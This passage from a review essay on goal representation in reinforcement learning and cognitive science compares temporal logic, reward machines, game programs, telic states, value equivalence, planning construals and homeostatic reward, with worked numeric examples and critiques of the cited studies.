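Temporal logic and rewards can each express some goals that the other can't. Subramani and colleagues compared 17 ways of stating an objective. They counted one as at least as expressive as another if, in every finite environment, it could produce every ranking of policies that the other could. They considered only policies that choose actions, possibly at random, based on the current state alone. They settled the comparison for all 289 ordered pairs.

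A temporal formula can't express degrees of success. Suppose a designer thinks staying in cell 5 is good, staying in cell 4 is an acceptable fallback and staying in cell 1 is a disaster. Compare three policies, one that settles in each cell. If nothing is random, each policy produces a single run, and a formula is either true or false of that run, so at least two of the policies must tie. A Markov reward can rank all three by giving 2 for each step in cell 5, 1 in cell 4 and 0 in cell 1.

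A logical formula can express a sudden jump in value that rewards cannot. Suppose the formula is "never C" and an agent has a small probability ε of stepping onto C at every step. If ε is one in a million, the agent has about a 37% chance of avoiding C for a million steps, but no chance of avoiding it forever. It therefore gets the same score as an agent with ε at one half, and only an agent with ε at exactly zero scores 1. Neither a Markov reward nor a reward machine can reproduce this ranking. With discounting, a tiny change in the policy changes its value only a little, so if every positive ε gave the same value, an ε of zero would have to give that value too.

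This extra expressivity doesn't look very useful. Most designers who want the agent to avoid C would prefer a one-in-a-million risk of reaching it to a one-in-two risk, and a discounted penalty ranks the two correctly. Being unable to express a fallback seems like the more serious limitation in practice, although a designer could work around it by using several formulas in order of priority.

Other ways of stating objectives have different limits. If an agent maximises its average reward over an infinite future, its first million steps don't affect that average unless they change what happens later. Subramani and colleagues also describe a goal that no reward can express, even one that depends on the whole history: achieve an outcome with a probability of at least 50%, with no extra credit for a higher probability. With only two possible outcomes, expected reward changes linearly with the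 probability, so if 50% is better than 40%, 60% must be better than 50%. An objective can express this goal if it calculates the expected return first and then checks whether it reaches a threshold.

Abel and Ho's table of goal languages marks temporal logic and average reward as more expressive than Markov reward. Subramani and colleagues' results support only a weaker claim, since temporal logic and average reward can each express some rankings that Markov reward can't, but each also misses some that Markov reward can express. The table is right that reward machines, which it groups with temporal logic, are more expressive, because a reward machine with one internal state is just a Markov reward. The table also lists dynamic programming as a practical advantage of both Markov reward and temporal logic, and adds that temporal logic lets a designer build a goal from separate statements. It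 lists the practical advantages of satisficing, in which an agent settles for a good enough outcome, as unknown.

Temporal logic, reward machines and average reward can each express a ranking of policies that the other two can't, so no language is best on this evidence. Writing down any ranking directly is the most expressive option, but Subramani and colleagues suspect that nobody can optimise the options at the top of their hierarchy in general. They did not study how hard each option is to optimise, which a designer would also need to know.

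### Games that people invent

People's goals can be much more elaborate than visiting two places in order. In *Goals as reward-producing programs*, Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2025) mention Gareth Wild, who set out to park in every space of a supermarket car park. For a car park with 20 spaces, a reward machine that records which ones he has used needs about a million internal states, one for each possible combination of used spaces. A program can state the same goal in one line: for every space, park in it at least once.

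Davidson and colleagues represent a goal as a program that reads a record of an agent's behaviour and returns a score. They see three advantages: goals can share parts, each part has an explicit meaning, and running the program shows whether someone has fully or partly achieved the goal.

To collect examples of goals, Davidson and colleagues placed online participants in a simulation of a child's bedroom full of toys and asked each to invent a single-player game with a scoring system. Participants described their games in ordinary language and could play and revise them. The team excluded games that broke the rules, duplicated others or were too unclear or complex, which left 98. They translated these by hand into a small programming language based on one that researchers use to state planning problems. Each program describes how to play and how to score, and can also specify how to set up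 the room and when the game ends.

A program for throwing balls into a bin might check for three things in order: the player holds a ball, the ball moves while the player isn't holding it, and the ball comes to rest in the bin. The second condition was the most common component in the collection, with 62 uses. Davidson and colleagues counted 126 different components. The five most common made up almost half of all uses, while 63 appeared only once, so people reused familiar components but also invented new ones. People also relied on physical common sense. Many games involved throwing balls or stacking blocks, but nobody asked the player to stack balls.

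This is good evidence that programs can represent a wide range of games, but weaker evidence about goals in general. Each game came with a score, but the instructions required one. Davidson and colleagues reply that any goal can be scored by rewarding its achievement, though they admit that it isn't obvious how to write "I want to do well in school" as a program.

They then built a model that generates new games. It rates each program with a weighted sum of 89 features, such as the program's size, whether it contains redundant conditions and whether its parts refer to the same objects. To set the weights, they made 1,024 damaged copies of each human-created game, each time replacing a random part of its program with randomly generated code, and trained the model to rate the originals above the copies.

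The search for new games starts from random programs and keeps an archive with 2,000 slots. Each slot is for a different type of game, defined by features such as the number of throwing and stacking elements. The model repeatedly picks a game from the archive and changes it, sometimes by swapping in part of another game. It keeps the new version if the matching slot is empty or holds a game with a lower rating. This produces variety as well as high ratings, because a new game can only replace one of the same type.

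The human games occupied only 47 of the 2,000 slots. Davidson and colleagues called a generated game "matched" if its slot also contained a human game and "unmatched" otherwise. They asked 100 new participants to rate nine games each, three human, three matched and three unmatched, without telling them which were which. The differences below come from a statistical model that adjusts for the individual raters and games:

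| Question | Human minus matched | Human minus unmatched |
|---|---|---|
| How human-like? | 0.20 | 1.40* |
| How fun to play? | 0.14 | 1.02* |
| How understandable? | 0.00 | 1.04* |
| How creative? | 0.23 | 0.49 |

An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference. Davidson and colleagues' conclusion that people couldn't distinguish the matched games from the human ones is a little strong. The standard error for human-likeness is 0.27, so the data are compatible with a gap of about 0.7, half the gap for unmatched games. Raters also didn't agree much with each other. For both human and generated games, they read descriptions that the language model GPT-4 had helped write from the programs. Treating both kinds of game the same way was fair, but the descriptions may have hidden some differences.

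The unmatched games show what the model lacks. In one, the player is supposed to stack blocks and throw golf balls into a bin, but loses four points for each ball that lands there. The program is valid and each part makes sense separately, but a player who wanted a high score would ignore the instruction to throw the balls. A structured language makes this kind of mistake easier to spot than a bare reward function would, but it doesn't prevent it.

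### Rewriting a reward without changing the task

Some changes to a goal's form are guaranteed to preserve its meaning. Abel and Ho's example is potential-based reward shaping, the method that repaired the shuttling agent in the corridor by adding F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move. Over a run of T steps, the discounted bonuses add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big]=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

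because the intermediate potentials cancel. The first term on the right is 0 if final states have a potential of 0, and it shrinks to nothing in a run that never ends, as long as γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. Every policy's value from the starting state therefore changes by −Φ(s₀), which preserves the full ranking of policies as well as the best one.

Other bonuses come with no such guarantee. Abel and Ho cite a 1999 result by Ng and colleagues that a shaping reward must be a difference of potentials, or the best behaviour may change. Their example is someone training to run a marathon in under four hours who also wants to run faster each day than the day before. If improving earns a bonus and slipping back carries no penalty, the runner does best by alternating slow and fast days. With a bonus of 1 and a discount of 0.9, alternating forever is worth about 5.3, starting from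 a slow day. If slow days instead have a potential of 0 and fast days a potential of 1, each improvement earns 0.9 and each slip carries a penalty of 1. The slip comes a step later, so its penalty is discounted to 0.9 and cancels the reward for improving.

The same method works with reward machines, which may otherwise give reward only at the end of a long task. In the machine for A and B, let the potential be 0.5 in the state "A visited" and 0 in the other states. With a discount of 0.9, reaching A earns 0.45, and reaching B earns 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. An agent that reaches A on its first step and B on its second has a return of 0.45 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.9, the same as without the bonuses. But half of that return comes from reaching A, so the agent can learn from a run that never gets to B.

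### Where the number comes back

Most of these languages still produce a number. A temporal formula gives each run a 0 or a 1, a reward machine gives a reward at each step, and a game program gives a score. *Modeling Goal Selection with Program Synthesis* (Byers et al., 2024) uses a handwritten grammar that maps states to reward functions. *Goal inference using reward-producing programs in a novel physics environment* (Davidson, Todd and colleagues, 2025) turns descriptions of games into "precise scoring systems". Classical planning is an exception, because a planner can search for actions that make a logical condition true without calculating a reward.

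In the other cases, the structure generates the reward instead of replacing it. Davidson and Gureckis's objection to turning goals *directly* into reward functions still has force, since a person can check "never C" or edit one clause of a game far more easily than they can check or edit a table of numbers. But a learning algorithm that receives only the resulting rewards gains nothing from the clearer form. To benefit, it needs access to the formula, machine or program itself, for example to replay one step under several machine states.

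## Letting the goal decide what counts as a state

A temporal formula or a reward machine refers to conditions such as "the agent is at A", so somebody must already have decided which situations count as being at A. In reinforcement learning, the designer usually chooses the states first, such as the five cells of the corridor, and then attaches rewards to them. Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025), in *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, propose that for people and animals the goal comes first and determines which situations the agent needs to tell apart. Someone crossing a busy road needs to notice the pedestrian signal, while someone hailing a taxi on the same road needs to notice which vehicles are free.

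### Facts and values in a world model

Modellers usually choose the states first and then define a reward function on them. This order assumes that an agent's description of the world comes before its evaluation of it. Amir and colleagues connect this assumption to David Hume's warning against inferring what ought to be from what is, and to control theory, where a state is whatever one needs to know to predict a system. For a pendulum, the state is its angle and angular velocity. Even this apparently neutral description serves a purpose, because physicists chose those variables to predict and control the pendulum.

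Their alternative draws on Dharmakīrti, a Buddhist philosopher from around the seventh century. He held that only particular perceptions are real and that people impose categories on them according to what they want. Someone who wants to drink water may group different objects as cups because each would serve the purpose.

This is a plausible account of where categories come from, but the formal theory still separates facts from values. It assumes that the agent has a fixed model of its environment, which gives the probability of each observation, and a separate preference over what it experiences. If a hungry rat becomes thirsty, its preference changes but the maze stays the same. Choosing categories to suit a goal doesn't violate Hume's warning, since it doesn't involve inferring the goal from the facts. The theory also takes the agent's possible observations and actions as given. Amir,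 Niv and Langdon (2023), in *States as goal-directed concepts*, admit that this "shifts the burden" from explaining states to explaining perception and movement, though they suggest that goals may shape those too.

### Routes to the park

Suppose you want to walk from home to the park, and there are six routes. If you only care about reaching the park, you can treat all six as one group. If you also want coffee on the way, the routes that pass a café form one group and the rest form another. Amir and colleagues call these groups telic states, from the Greek *telos*, an end or purpose.

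The formal definition follows Bowling and colleagues in treating a goal g as a preference over probability distributions of histories, which Amir and colleagues call experiences. Two distributions A and B are equivalent, written A ∼ B, if each is at least as good as the other. The telic states are the resulting equivalence classes:

$$\mathcal{S}_g = \Delta(\mathcal{H})/\sim_g$$

where Δ(H) is the set of all distributions over finite experiences. Each distribution belongs to exactly one class, and everything within a class is equally good.

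The coffee goal has many more telic states when it ranks distributions instead of single routes. If you toss a coin to choose between a café route and a route without a café, you have a 50% chance of coffee. That is better than no chance and worse than certainty, so it belongs to a third telic state, and a 51% chance belongs to a fourth. Taken literally, the goal has a separate telic state for every probability between 0 and 1. More generally, if a goal satisfies the four classical axioms, each telic state is the set of distributions with the same expected utility, so that value is enough to identify it.

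### How far a policy is from a telic state

In a fixed environment, each policy π produces a distribution of experiences, P_π. To learn, the agent needs to know how far this distribution is from the telic state it wants. Amir and colleagues measure this with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution P differs from another, Q:

$$D(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_h P(h)\,\log\frac{P(h)}{Q(h)}$$

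The divergence is the average, over experiences drawn from P, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each one is under P than under Q. If P is a coin that lands heads 80% of the time and Q is a fair coin, it is 0.8 log 1.6 + 0.2 log 0.4, or about 0.19 with natural logarithms. It is zero when the distributions are identical. Unlike an ordinary distance, it depends on the order of the distributions, so swapping the two coins gives about 0.22.

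The telic distance from a policy to a telic state S is the smallest divergence between any distribution in S and the policy's own:

$$R = \min_{P\in S} D(P\,\|\,P_\pi)$$

The distribution P* that gives this minimum is the information projection of the policy onto S.

Sanov's theorem, a result about unlikely samples, is the reason for choosing this measure. The chance of at least 8 heads in 10 tosses of a fair coin is 5.5%, while the chance of at least 80 in 100 is about one in 1.8 billion. The probability shrinks exponentially with the number of tosses, at the rate of 0.19 calculated above, which is the divergence between the fair coin and one that lands heads 80% of the time. Sanov's theorem extends this to sets of distributions. As the agent samples more experiences from its policy, the chance that their frequencies fall in S shrinks at a rate given by the telic distance. A policy at a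 smaller distance is therefore exponentially more likely to produce experiences that look like the desired ones.

The learning rule adjusts the policy's parameters θ to reduce the distance, with a step size η:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla_\theta D(P^*\,\|\,P_{\pi_\theta})$$

### Two levers and a target of eight wins

Amir and colleagues illustrate the rule with a two-armed bandit, a standard test problem in which the agent repeatedly chooses between two levers. Suppose the left lever wins 80% of the time and the right lever 20%. The agent starts by choosing left with probability θ = 0.5, and its goal is an average of 8 wins in 10 trials.

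At the start, 40% of trials are wins on the left, 10% are losses on the left, 10% are wins on the right and 40% are losses on the right. The projection is the nearest distribution with 80% wins. It makes wins more common but keeps the same split between left and right within wins and within losses. Left accounts for 80% of the wins and 20% of the losses, so its share in the projection is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If the agent holds this projection fixed and follows the learning rule, it ends up choosing left 68% of the time.

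That policy averages only 6.1 wins, because the projection reaches 8 partly through luck. In it, the left lever wins 94% of the time and the right lever 50%. The agent can copy the projection's choices, but it can't copy the luckier levers. It therefore has to calculate a new projection from its new policy, and then another:

| Chance of choosing left | Average wins in 10 | Left's share in the new projection |
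|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5.0 | 0.68 |
| 0.68 | 6.1 | 0.79 |
| 0.79 | 6.7 | 0.84 |
| 0.84 | 7.1 | 0.88 |

In the peer-reviewed version of *States as goal-directed concepts*, Amir, Niv and Langdon (2024) conclude that the best policy matches the choice rates in the projection. They compare this to probability matching, the tendency of people in repeated choice experiments to choose an option about as often as it wins. For example, if left wins 80% of the time, people choose it about 80% of the time, although always choosing left would win more.

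The comparison fails once the agent recalculates the projection, as the general learning rule requires. The chance of choosing left passes 0.8 and keeps rising towards 1, although it takes dozens of updates to exceed 0.99. Only "always left" averages 8 wins, so the agent ends up acting exactly as a reward maximiser would. With a lower target, the agent stops changing its policy when its average equals the target. It would settle at 0.8 if the target were 6.8 wins, but nothing links that target to the left lever's chance of winning. At any such stopping point, the projection is the policy's own distribution, so the policy trivially matches its choice rates.

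### When a telic state is out of reach

An agent may be able to change its policy only a little at a time. Amir, Langdon and Tiomkin (2024), in *Learning telic-controllable state representations*, call a set of telic states telic-controllable if the agent can reach all of them from its default policy through a finite series of updates, each with a divergence of at most δ. If a telic state is out of reach, their algorithm adds an intermediate one. It mixes the agent's current distribution with that distribution's projection onto the distant state, moving as far towards the projection as δ allows. Distributions close to this mixture form the new telic state, which the revised goal ranks between the agent's current state and the distant one.

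In the paper's example, an agent starts at position 0 on a line and takes 30 random steps. Its policy sets the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each step, so its final position follows a normal distribution with mean 30μ and standard deviation √30 σ. Its goal is to finish between 1 and 3, where there might be food, and to avoid finishing between −3 and −1, where there might be a puff of air. Policies that make finishing in the food region at least 10 percentage points more likely than finishing in the air-puff region form one telic state, policies that do the reverse form another, and all other policies form a third. The default policy, with μ = 0 and σ = 1, is in the third. Each update can change the policy by up to 1 bit per step (about 0.69 in natural-log units).

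Amir and colleagues then move the centre of the food from 2 to 2.5 and report that its telic state is now out of reach, so the algorithm has to add an intermediate state. But under their own formulas, the food's telic state is still within reach. A policy with μ = 0.083 and σ = 0.5 has a 28.5% chance of finishing at the moved food and a 7.8% chance of finishing at the air puff, and it needs only about 0.46 bits per step. The intermediate policy they print has a mean step of 1.37, which would take the agent to about 41, far past the food.

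The method makes more sense if the food is much further away, say between 59 and 61. No policy within 1 bit of the default then has even a 10% chance of reaching it. But a mean step of 1.1 costs 0.87 bits and takes the agent to about 33, and from that policy, a mean step of 2 costs another 0.58 bits and takes it to about 60. The original goal ranks finishing near 33 no higher than finishing near 0, so an intermediate telic state gives the agent a reason to make the first change. (The formal definition already counts the food as reachable, because it allows both updates to happen without entering a new telic state in between. The algorithm's search continues only from updates that do enter one.)

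Adding a telic state resembles reward shaping, but it changes the ranking of policies, which potential-based shaping does not. Amir and colleagues see this change as an advantage and propose controllability as a criterion for choosing goals, which the next section covers.

### Near-equality and missing information

No real agent can tell a 50% chance of coffee from a 50.1% chance. Amir and colleagues therefore introduce a tolerance ε and treat two distributions as equivalent if their chances of success differ by at most ε. But this relation isn't transitive. Suppose ε is 10 percentage points and three ways of choosing a route give a 50%, 58% and 66% chance of coffee. The first is equivalent to the second and the second to the third, but the first and third differ by 16 points. The relation therefore no longer partitions experience into classes of equivalent options.

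Fixed cut-offs would restore the partition, and the 30-step example in effect uses them, at plus and minus 10 points. Policies that favour the food by 9.9 and 10.1 points then belong to different telic states, while policies that favour it by 10.1 and 90 points belong to the same one. This is workable, but the classes now depend on where the cut-offs are set as well as on what the agent wants.

Human preferences can be intransitive too. Amir and colleagues suggest that this comes from random variation in the experiences people sample before choosing. That could explain occasional reversals, but it is less convincing when someone reliably ignores small differences, which is how the tolerance works.

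A more serious difficulty is that an agent can't always tell what to do next from how good its experience is. Suppose the agent in the five-cell corridor wants to reach cell 3 and may start in cell 1 or cell 5. Neither start has reached the goal, so as experiences they are equally good and belong to the same telic state. But the agent has to step forward from cell 1 and back from cell 5. Amir and colleagues describe policies that choose actions from the estimated telic state alone, and such a policy would have to treat the two starts alike. They acknowledge that this kind of grouping loses information and may not be optimal. Pitis's method avoids the problem because it never merges histories that end in different places.

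### What the rat data can test

The theory's only test on behavioural data uses an earlier experiment with rats. On each trial, a rat smelled an odour and then poked its nose into one of two wells to get sugar water. Two of the odours each indicated one well, and a third left the choice open. During each block of trials, one well delivered either more liquid or the same liquid sooner, and the experimenters changed the arrangement between blocks without a signal. Amir and colleagues gave each rat's record h a score:

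$$g(h) = \frac{1}{N}\big[\beta_1(\text{big}-\text{small}) + \beta_2(\text{short}-\text{long}) + \beta_3(\text{right}-\text{left})\big]$$

The terms in brackets count large and small amounts, short and long delays, and pokes to each side. N is the length of the record. For each rat, the researchers chose the weights β that maximised its average score, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. They did the same for simulated rats that chose at random.

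The real rats had significantly larger weights for amount and delay than the simulated rats, but not for side. They also had higher scores. For one rat, whose results Amir and colleagues show in detail, reaction times were longer at higher scores and had no significant correlation with trial number.

This is weak evidence for telic states. The weights that maximise the score are proportional to the average differences in the data. If a rat's averages were 0.3 for amount, 0.4 for delay and 0 for side, its weights would be 0.6, 0.8 and 0. The weights summarise what the rat obtained, and the comparison with random choices mainly confirms that the rats had learned the task. The score is also an average of rewards for particular outcomes and actions, so a reward-based model could use the same formula. The link with reaction times is more interesting, but it needs testing in more animals, with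 a prediction made in advance.

Other predictions remain untested. Amir and colleagues expect telic agents to learn faster than reward-optimising ones when food depends on visiting several places in order, each within a time limit. They argue that a Markov reward would usually need an exponentially large set of states for this task, with a separate memory for each place. That estimate seems too high if a missed deadline sends the animal back to the start, because a progress counter and a clock are then enough. With ten places and limits of up to 20 steps, these have fewer than 200 combined settings. The prediction also assumes that the agent already has a detailed representation of its goal. A reward-based agent with access to a reward machine has much the same information, so a fair comparison would have to include such an agent.

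They also predict that brain areas thought to encode states will turn out to encode preferences too. Some recordings suggest that maps in the hippocampus, a region involved in memory and navigation, change with the animal's goal. But several reward-based models don't imply a fixed map, so this change would not be surprising under them.

### Models that keep only what affects value

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, start from an ordinary reward-maximising agent that plans with a learned model of its environment. Such a model is usually trained to predict the next state as accurately as possible. An agent with limited capacity may then use much of that capacity on details that don't affect its plans.

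Their alternative keeps only what planning needs. To evaluate a policy π, a planner starts with a function v that assigns a value to each state, and repeatedly replaces it with

$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[r(s,a) + \gamma\,v(s')\big]$$

where the average covers the policy's actions a and the next states s′. This is a Bellman update. Two models are value equivalent, for a given set of policies and a given set of functions v, if they always produce the same update.

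The walk to the park shows how this depends on the goal. Suppose that from one corner you are equally likely to pass the café or the bank, and that either place is worth 0.9 because the park is the next step. With no immediate reward and γ = 0.9, the update at the corner is 0.81. A simpler model that wrongly predicts you will always pass the bank also gives 0.81, so for this purpose it is as good as the true one. If the trip counts only if you get coffee, the café is still worth 0.9 but the bank is worth 0. The true model then gives 0.405, and the simpler one gives 0. Changing the reward has made it necessary to distinguish the two places, as it did with telic states.

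Adding more policies and functions leaves fewer equivalent models. In a world with 10 states and 2 actions, the transition probabilities contain 180 free numbers. Requiring equivalence for 2 sufficiently different policies and 3 independent functions leaves at most 140 of them free, and requiring it for 10 independent functions leaves only the true model. An agent that must prepare for every possible goal therefore has to learn everything about its environment.

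Grimm and colleagues compared value-equivalent models with models trained for accurate prediction on two small grid tasks and on balancing a pole on a moving cart. The agent learned a model from random actions, planned with it and then tried out the plan. The value-equivalent models led to better policies, especially when the models had little capacity. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) describes the advantage as the ability to ignore aspects of the environment unrelated to the task.

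Critics of reward-based models would point out that the theory assumes the agent already has well-defined states. But Grimm and colleagues argue that value equivalence underlies several working systems, including DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero, and those systems learn their states and their model together from observations. Grimm and colleagues leave open whether value equivalence alone could determine which states to use.

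### What people notice in a maze

The other reward-based account comes from psychology and has much better evidence from people. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, propose that a person planning a route first selects which parts of the problem to consider. They call this selection a construal. For a construal c, the person works out the best plan π_c as if nothing else existed, then carries it out in the real world. The value of the construal is

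$$\mathrm{VOR}(c) = U(\pi_c) - |c|$$

where U is the plan's expected utility in the real task and |c| is the number of elements considered.

Suppose each step in a maze gives a reward of −1, with a discount of 0.99. Obstacle A blocks the direct route, and obstacle B is in a distant corner. Someone who ignores both walks into A and stays stuck there, for a total discounted reward of −100. Someone who considers only A finds a 12-step route with a total of about −11.4. Subtracting 1 for the obstacle considered gives this construal a value of about −12.4. Considering B as well leaves the route unchanged and lowers the value to about −13.4. The model therefore predicts that people will notice A and ignore B.

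In the first experiment, 161 participants each moved a dot through 12 mazes with seven obstacles per maze, then rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. The model's predictions matched these ratings well. People might just remember the obstacles they pass, so Ho and colleagues designed further mazes in which some obstacles were far from the best route but still important for choosing it. They hid all the obstacles once participants started to move, and afterwards asked 78 participants which of two locations had contained an obstacle. The model predicted their accuracy and confidence.

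Two control groups helped separate the effects of planning from those of seeing and moving. One group looked at the same patterns for just as long while doing an unrelated task. The other followed a trail of markers along routes that earlier participants had planned. The construal model still helped explain the planners' memories after Ho and colleagues controlled for both groups' answers. In another version, obstacles stayed hidden until participants pointed at them with the mouse, and the model predicted which ones they would inspect and for how long.

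Ho and colleagues also tested a version of the model in which people revise their construal while planning. They compared it with ten other predictors, including models of step-by-step search and an obstacle's distance from the route. On all nine measures, removing the construal model worsened the statistical fit either the most or the second most of any predictor.

This is strong evidence that people represent a problem selectively, according to what helps them plan, but much weaker evidence about how they do it. With seven obstacles there are 128 possible construals, and the researchers' program solved the maze for every one, which takes more work than solving the full maze once. Ho and colleagues say this procedure isn't meant to describe what happens in people's heads. The mazes were also simple, and every goal was a target location. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse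 planning* (2025) extends the model to driving, where a construal consists of the cars a driver takes into account.

### Where the two accounts come apart

Amir and colleagues say their theory "extends and complements" reward-based learning, with reward maximisation as one possible goal. Their examples of what lies beyond reward maximisation include musicians who enjoy the patterns in a piece and basketball players who enjoy moving in time with their team. Rewards may also be able to capture such patterns. Amir and colleagues formalise goals of this kind using a weighted count of how often certain observations follow certain actions and vice versa. A reward can express that count exactly if the state includes the previous action.

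A goal that no reward can express would be a better test. Subramani and colleagues' threshold goal is one candidate. Here it would mean having at least a 50% chance of reaching the park, with no credit for a higher chance. This goal has two telic states, one for policies that meet the threshold and one for policies that don't. A policy that reaches the park 20% of the time has a telic distance of about 0.22 from the better state, and the learning rule can raise its chance to 50% and then stop. None of the published examples or data analyses uses a goal like this.

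## Where an agent's goals come from

Telic states depend on a goal, but the theory doesn't explain how an agent gets one. In the standard model of reinforcement learning, the goal comes from the environment, which sends the agent a reward with each observation. This is true of a video game, which keeps score. But Juechems and Summerfield point out in *Where does value come from?* (2019) that an animal's environment provides no such score.

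An animal eating an apple senses its taste and smell but receives no numerical reward, so it has to work out for itself how good the apple is. Juechems and Summerfield call this the reward paradox. The usual reply is that evolution has equipped animals to turn sensations into rewards, and that hunger counts as part of the environment. A modeller can define the agent as only the part of the brain that makes decisions, which makes the stomach part of the environment.

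Juechems and Summerfield find this harder to defend for nerves before an exam or a vegetarian's principles, which also change what a hamburger is worth. A state can mathematically record a principle as easily as a blood sugar level. But the modeller then has to write the effect of every mood and principle into the reward function by hand, and the model doesn't explain any of them.

### Reward as a return to balance

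The homeostatic answer is that the body provides the standard. Animals keep variables such as temperature and blood glucose close to preferred levels, called set points. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, define an animal's drive D as the distance between its internal state H and its set points. Reward is the reduction in drive:

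$$r_t = D(H_t) - D(H_{t+1})$$

Suppose an animal's energy has a set point of 10 and a portion of food adds 3. At level 4, eating reduces the distance to the set point from 6 to 3, so the food is worth +3. At level 9, eating takes the animal from 1 below the set point to 2 above it, so the same food is worth −1.

Keramati and Gutkin also consider drives that grow faster than the distance. If the drive is the square of the distance, the food is worth 27 at level 4 and only 9 at level 7. The animal also becomes risk-averse. At level 4, a guaranteed portion of 3 is worth 27, while an even chance of 6 or nothing is worth 18 on average. One need can also reduce the value of meeting another. With one choice of parameters in their formula, if the animal is also 6 units short of water, the food's value at level 4 falls from 27 to about 14.

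An animal that maximises this reward also keeps its deviations small. Writing D₀, D₁ and so on for the drive at each step, the return is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t(D_t - D_{t+1}) = D_0 - (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{t-1}D_t$$

The animal can't change D₀, so it gets the highest return by minimising the discounted sum of later deviations. Without discounting, only the first and last drives would affect the return. An animal that let its energy fall from 4 to 0 before returning to 10 would then score 6, the same as one that ate at once. Keramati and Gutkin conclude that animals need to discount future rewards to stay stable. This follows only because they define reward as a change in drive. If an animal instead received a penalty of D at every step, it would have a reason to eat promptly even without discounting.

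The homeostatic reward is closely related to potential-based shaping. With a potential of −D, the shaping reward would be D(H_t) − γD(H_{t+1}), which never changes the best policy. The homeostatic reward equals this shaping reward minus (1 − γ)D(H_{t+1}), a small penalty for any remaining deviation, and this penalty is what makes the set point a goal.

### Replacing reward or deriving it

Juechems and Summerfield present the homeostatic view, in which animals try to reach desired states, as an alternative to maximising reward. But if the agent's state includes its internal levels, the homeostatic reward is an ordinary Markov reward, and Keramati and Gutkin prove that maximising it leads to the same behaviour as minimising discounted deviations from the desired state. The theory therefore still uses reward, but derives it from the desired states.

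The derivation is still valuable because, as Keramati and Gutkin note, it avoids the circular reasoning of explaining behaviour by reward while defining reward as whatever animals seek. A researcher can measure body temperature, for example, without knowing what the animal will choose.

The theory also explains some behaviour that simpler models don't. In an earlier experiment, researchers gave animals a warning cue each day and then injected them with ethanol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days, the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the researchers gave the cue without the ethanol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal. The animals had learned to warm themselves in advance, which a thermostat that reacts only to existing deviations can't do. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agents learned the same response. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors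 using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* later applied the approach to eating over long periods, and *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* applied it to the appetite for salt.

Taste is harder for the theory to explain. Thirsty animals learned to press a key for water in the mouth but not for water delivered straight to the stomach, although both relieve thirst. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that the brain estimates the benefit of food and drink from their taste, which would also explain why animals like saccharin. To explain overeating, however, they add a bonus for very tasty food, a plain reward that doesn't depend on need or on a set point.

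Juechems and Summerfield extend set points to ambitions such as financial stability or professional status. For example, a student first decides to become a lawyer, then values whatever brings her closer to being one. They also cite taxi drivers, who tend to go home once they have earned a fixed amount, even when customers are plentiful. This extension loses the main advantage of bodily set points, because nobody can measure a set point for status separately from what a person does and says. It also makes the explanation circular again, because if people choose goals for their reward, and reward is progress towards a goal, neither explains the other. Juechems and Summerfield acknowledge this and say they don't know how people compute goals. They suggest that some goals serve simpler needs, that others come from friends or advertising, and that the process is partly arbitrary.

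### Choosing goals by expected surprise

*Subjective functions* (Gershman, 2025) proposes a way for an agent to choose its goals, by putting one decision process inside another. The inner process is goal-conditioned reinforcement learning with a target state g. In the outer process, each action is a choice of g, so the agent chooses its own reward function. The outer process has its own value function, which Gershman calls a subjective function. It depends on features of the agent, such as its current expectations.

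If the agent chose goals by their ordinary value, it would keep choosing the nearest one. Gershman proposes that it should look for goals that will turn out better than it expects. At each step, the prediction error is

$$\delta_t = R_g(s_t) + \gamma \hat V_g(s_{t+1}) - \hat V_g(s_t)$$

where R_g is the reward for goal g and V̂_g is the agent's estimate of the value. The agent maximises the expected discounted sum of these errors. If the estimate stays fixed in the meantime, the intermediate terms cancel and leave

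$$U_g(s) = V_g(s) - \hat V_g(s)$$

the true value of pursuing the goal minus the agent's estimate of it. In the corridor with a discount of 0.9, an agent in cell 1 might face these choices:

| Goal | True value | Agent's estimate | Expected error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 2, which it knows well | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Cell 5, which it thinks is almost out of reach | 0.66 | 0.10 | 0.56 |
| A locked room | 0 | 0 | 0 |

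The agent chooses cell 5. Once it has learned the route, its estimate rises to 0.66 and the goal loses its appeal. The agent also gains nothing by declaring every state rewarding, since its expectations would rise too.

The prediction error is the goal's reward plus a shaping term with V̂ as the potential, so the best policy for any one goal stays the same. Gershman's objective differs from ordinary value only in the choice between goals, because it subtracts the value the agent already expects from each.

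One difficulty is that the agent must predict its own errors. If it has good reason to expect that cell 5 will be 0.56 better than its estimate, it should raise the estimate now, which would remove the expected error. The agent therefore needs two estimates that disagree, one of the value, which changes slowly, and another of the coming error. Gershman assumes that the value estimate is frozen or changes slowly, but he doesn't specify how the agent learns to predict the error for a goal it has hardly tried.

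The paper contains algebra and a review of existing findings, with no simulations or new experiments. Gershman says the framework isn't yet fully worked out as a practical algorithm. Some of the findings fit the framework well. In one study, most four- and five-year-olds who were asked to fetch a pencil took one within easy reach, but those invited to play a game to get one tended to jump for a higher pencil. Children at play may choose goals that they aren't sure they can achieve, although a simple taste for novelty would also explain the result.

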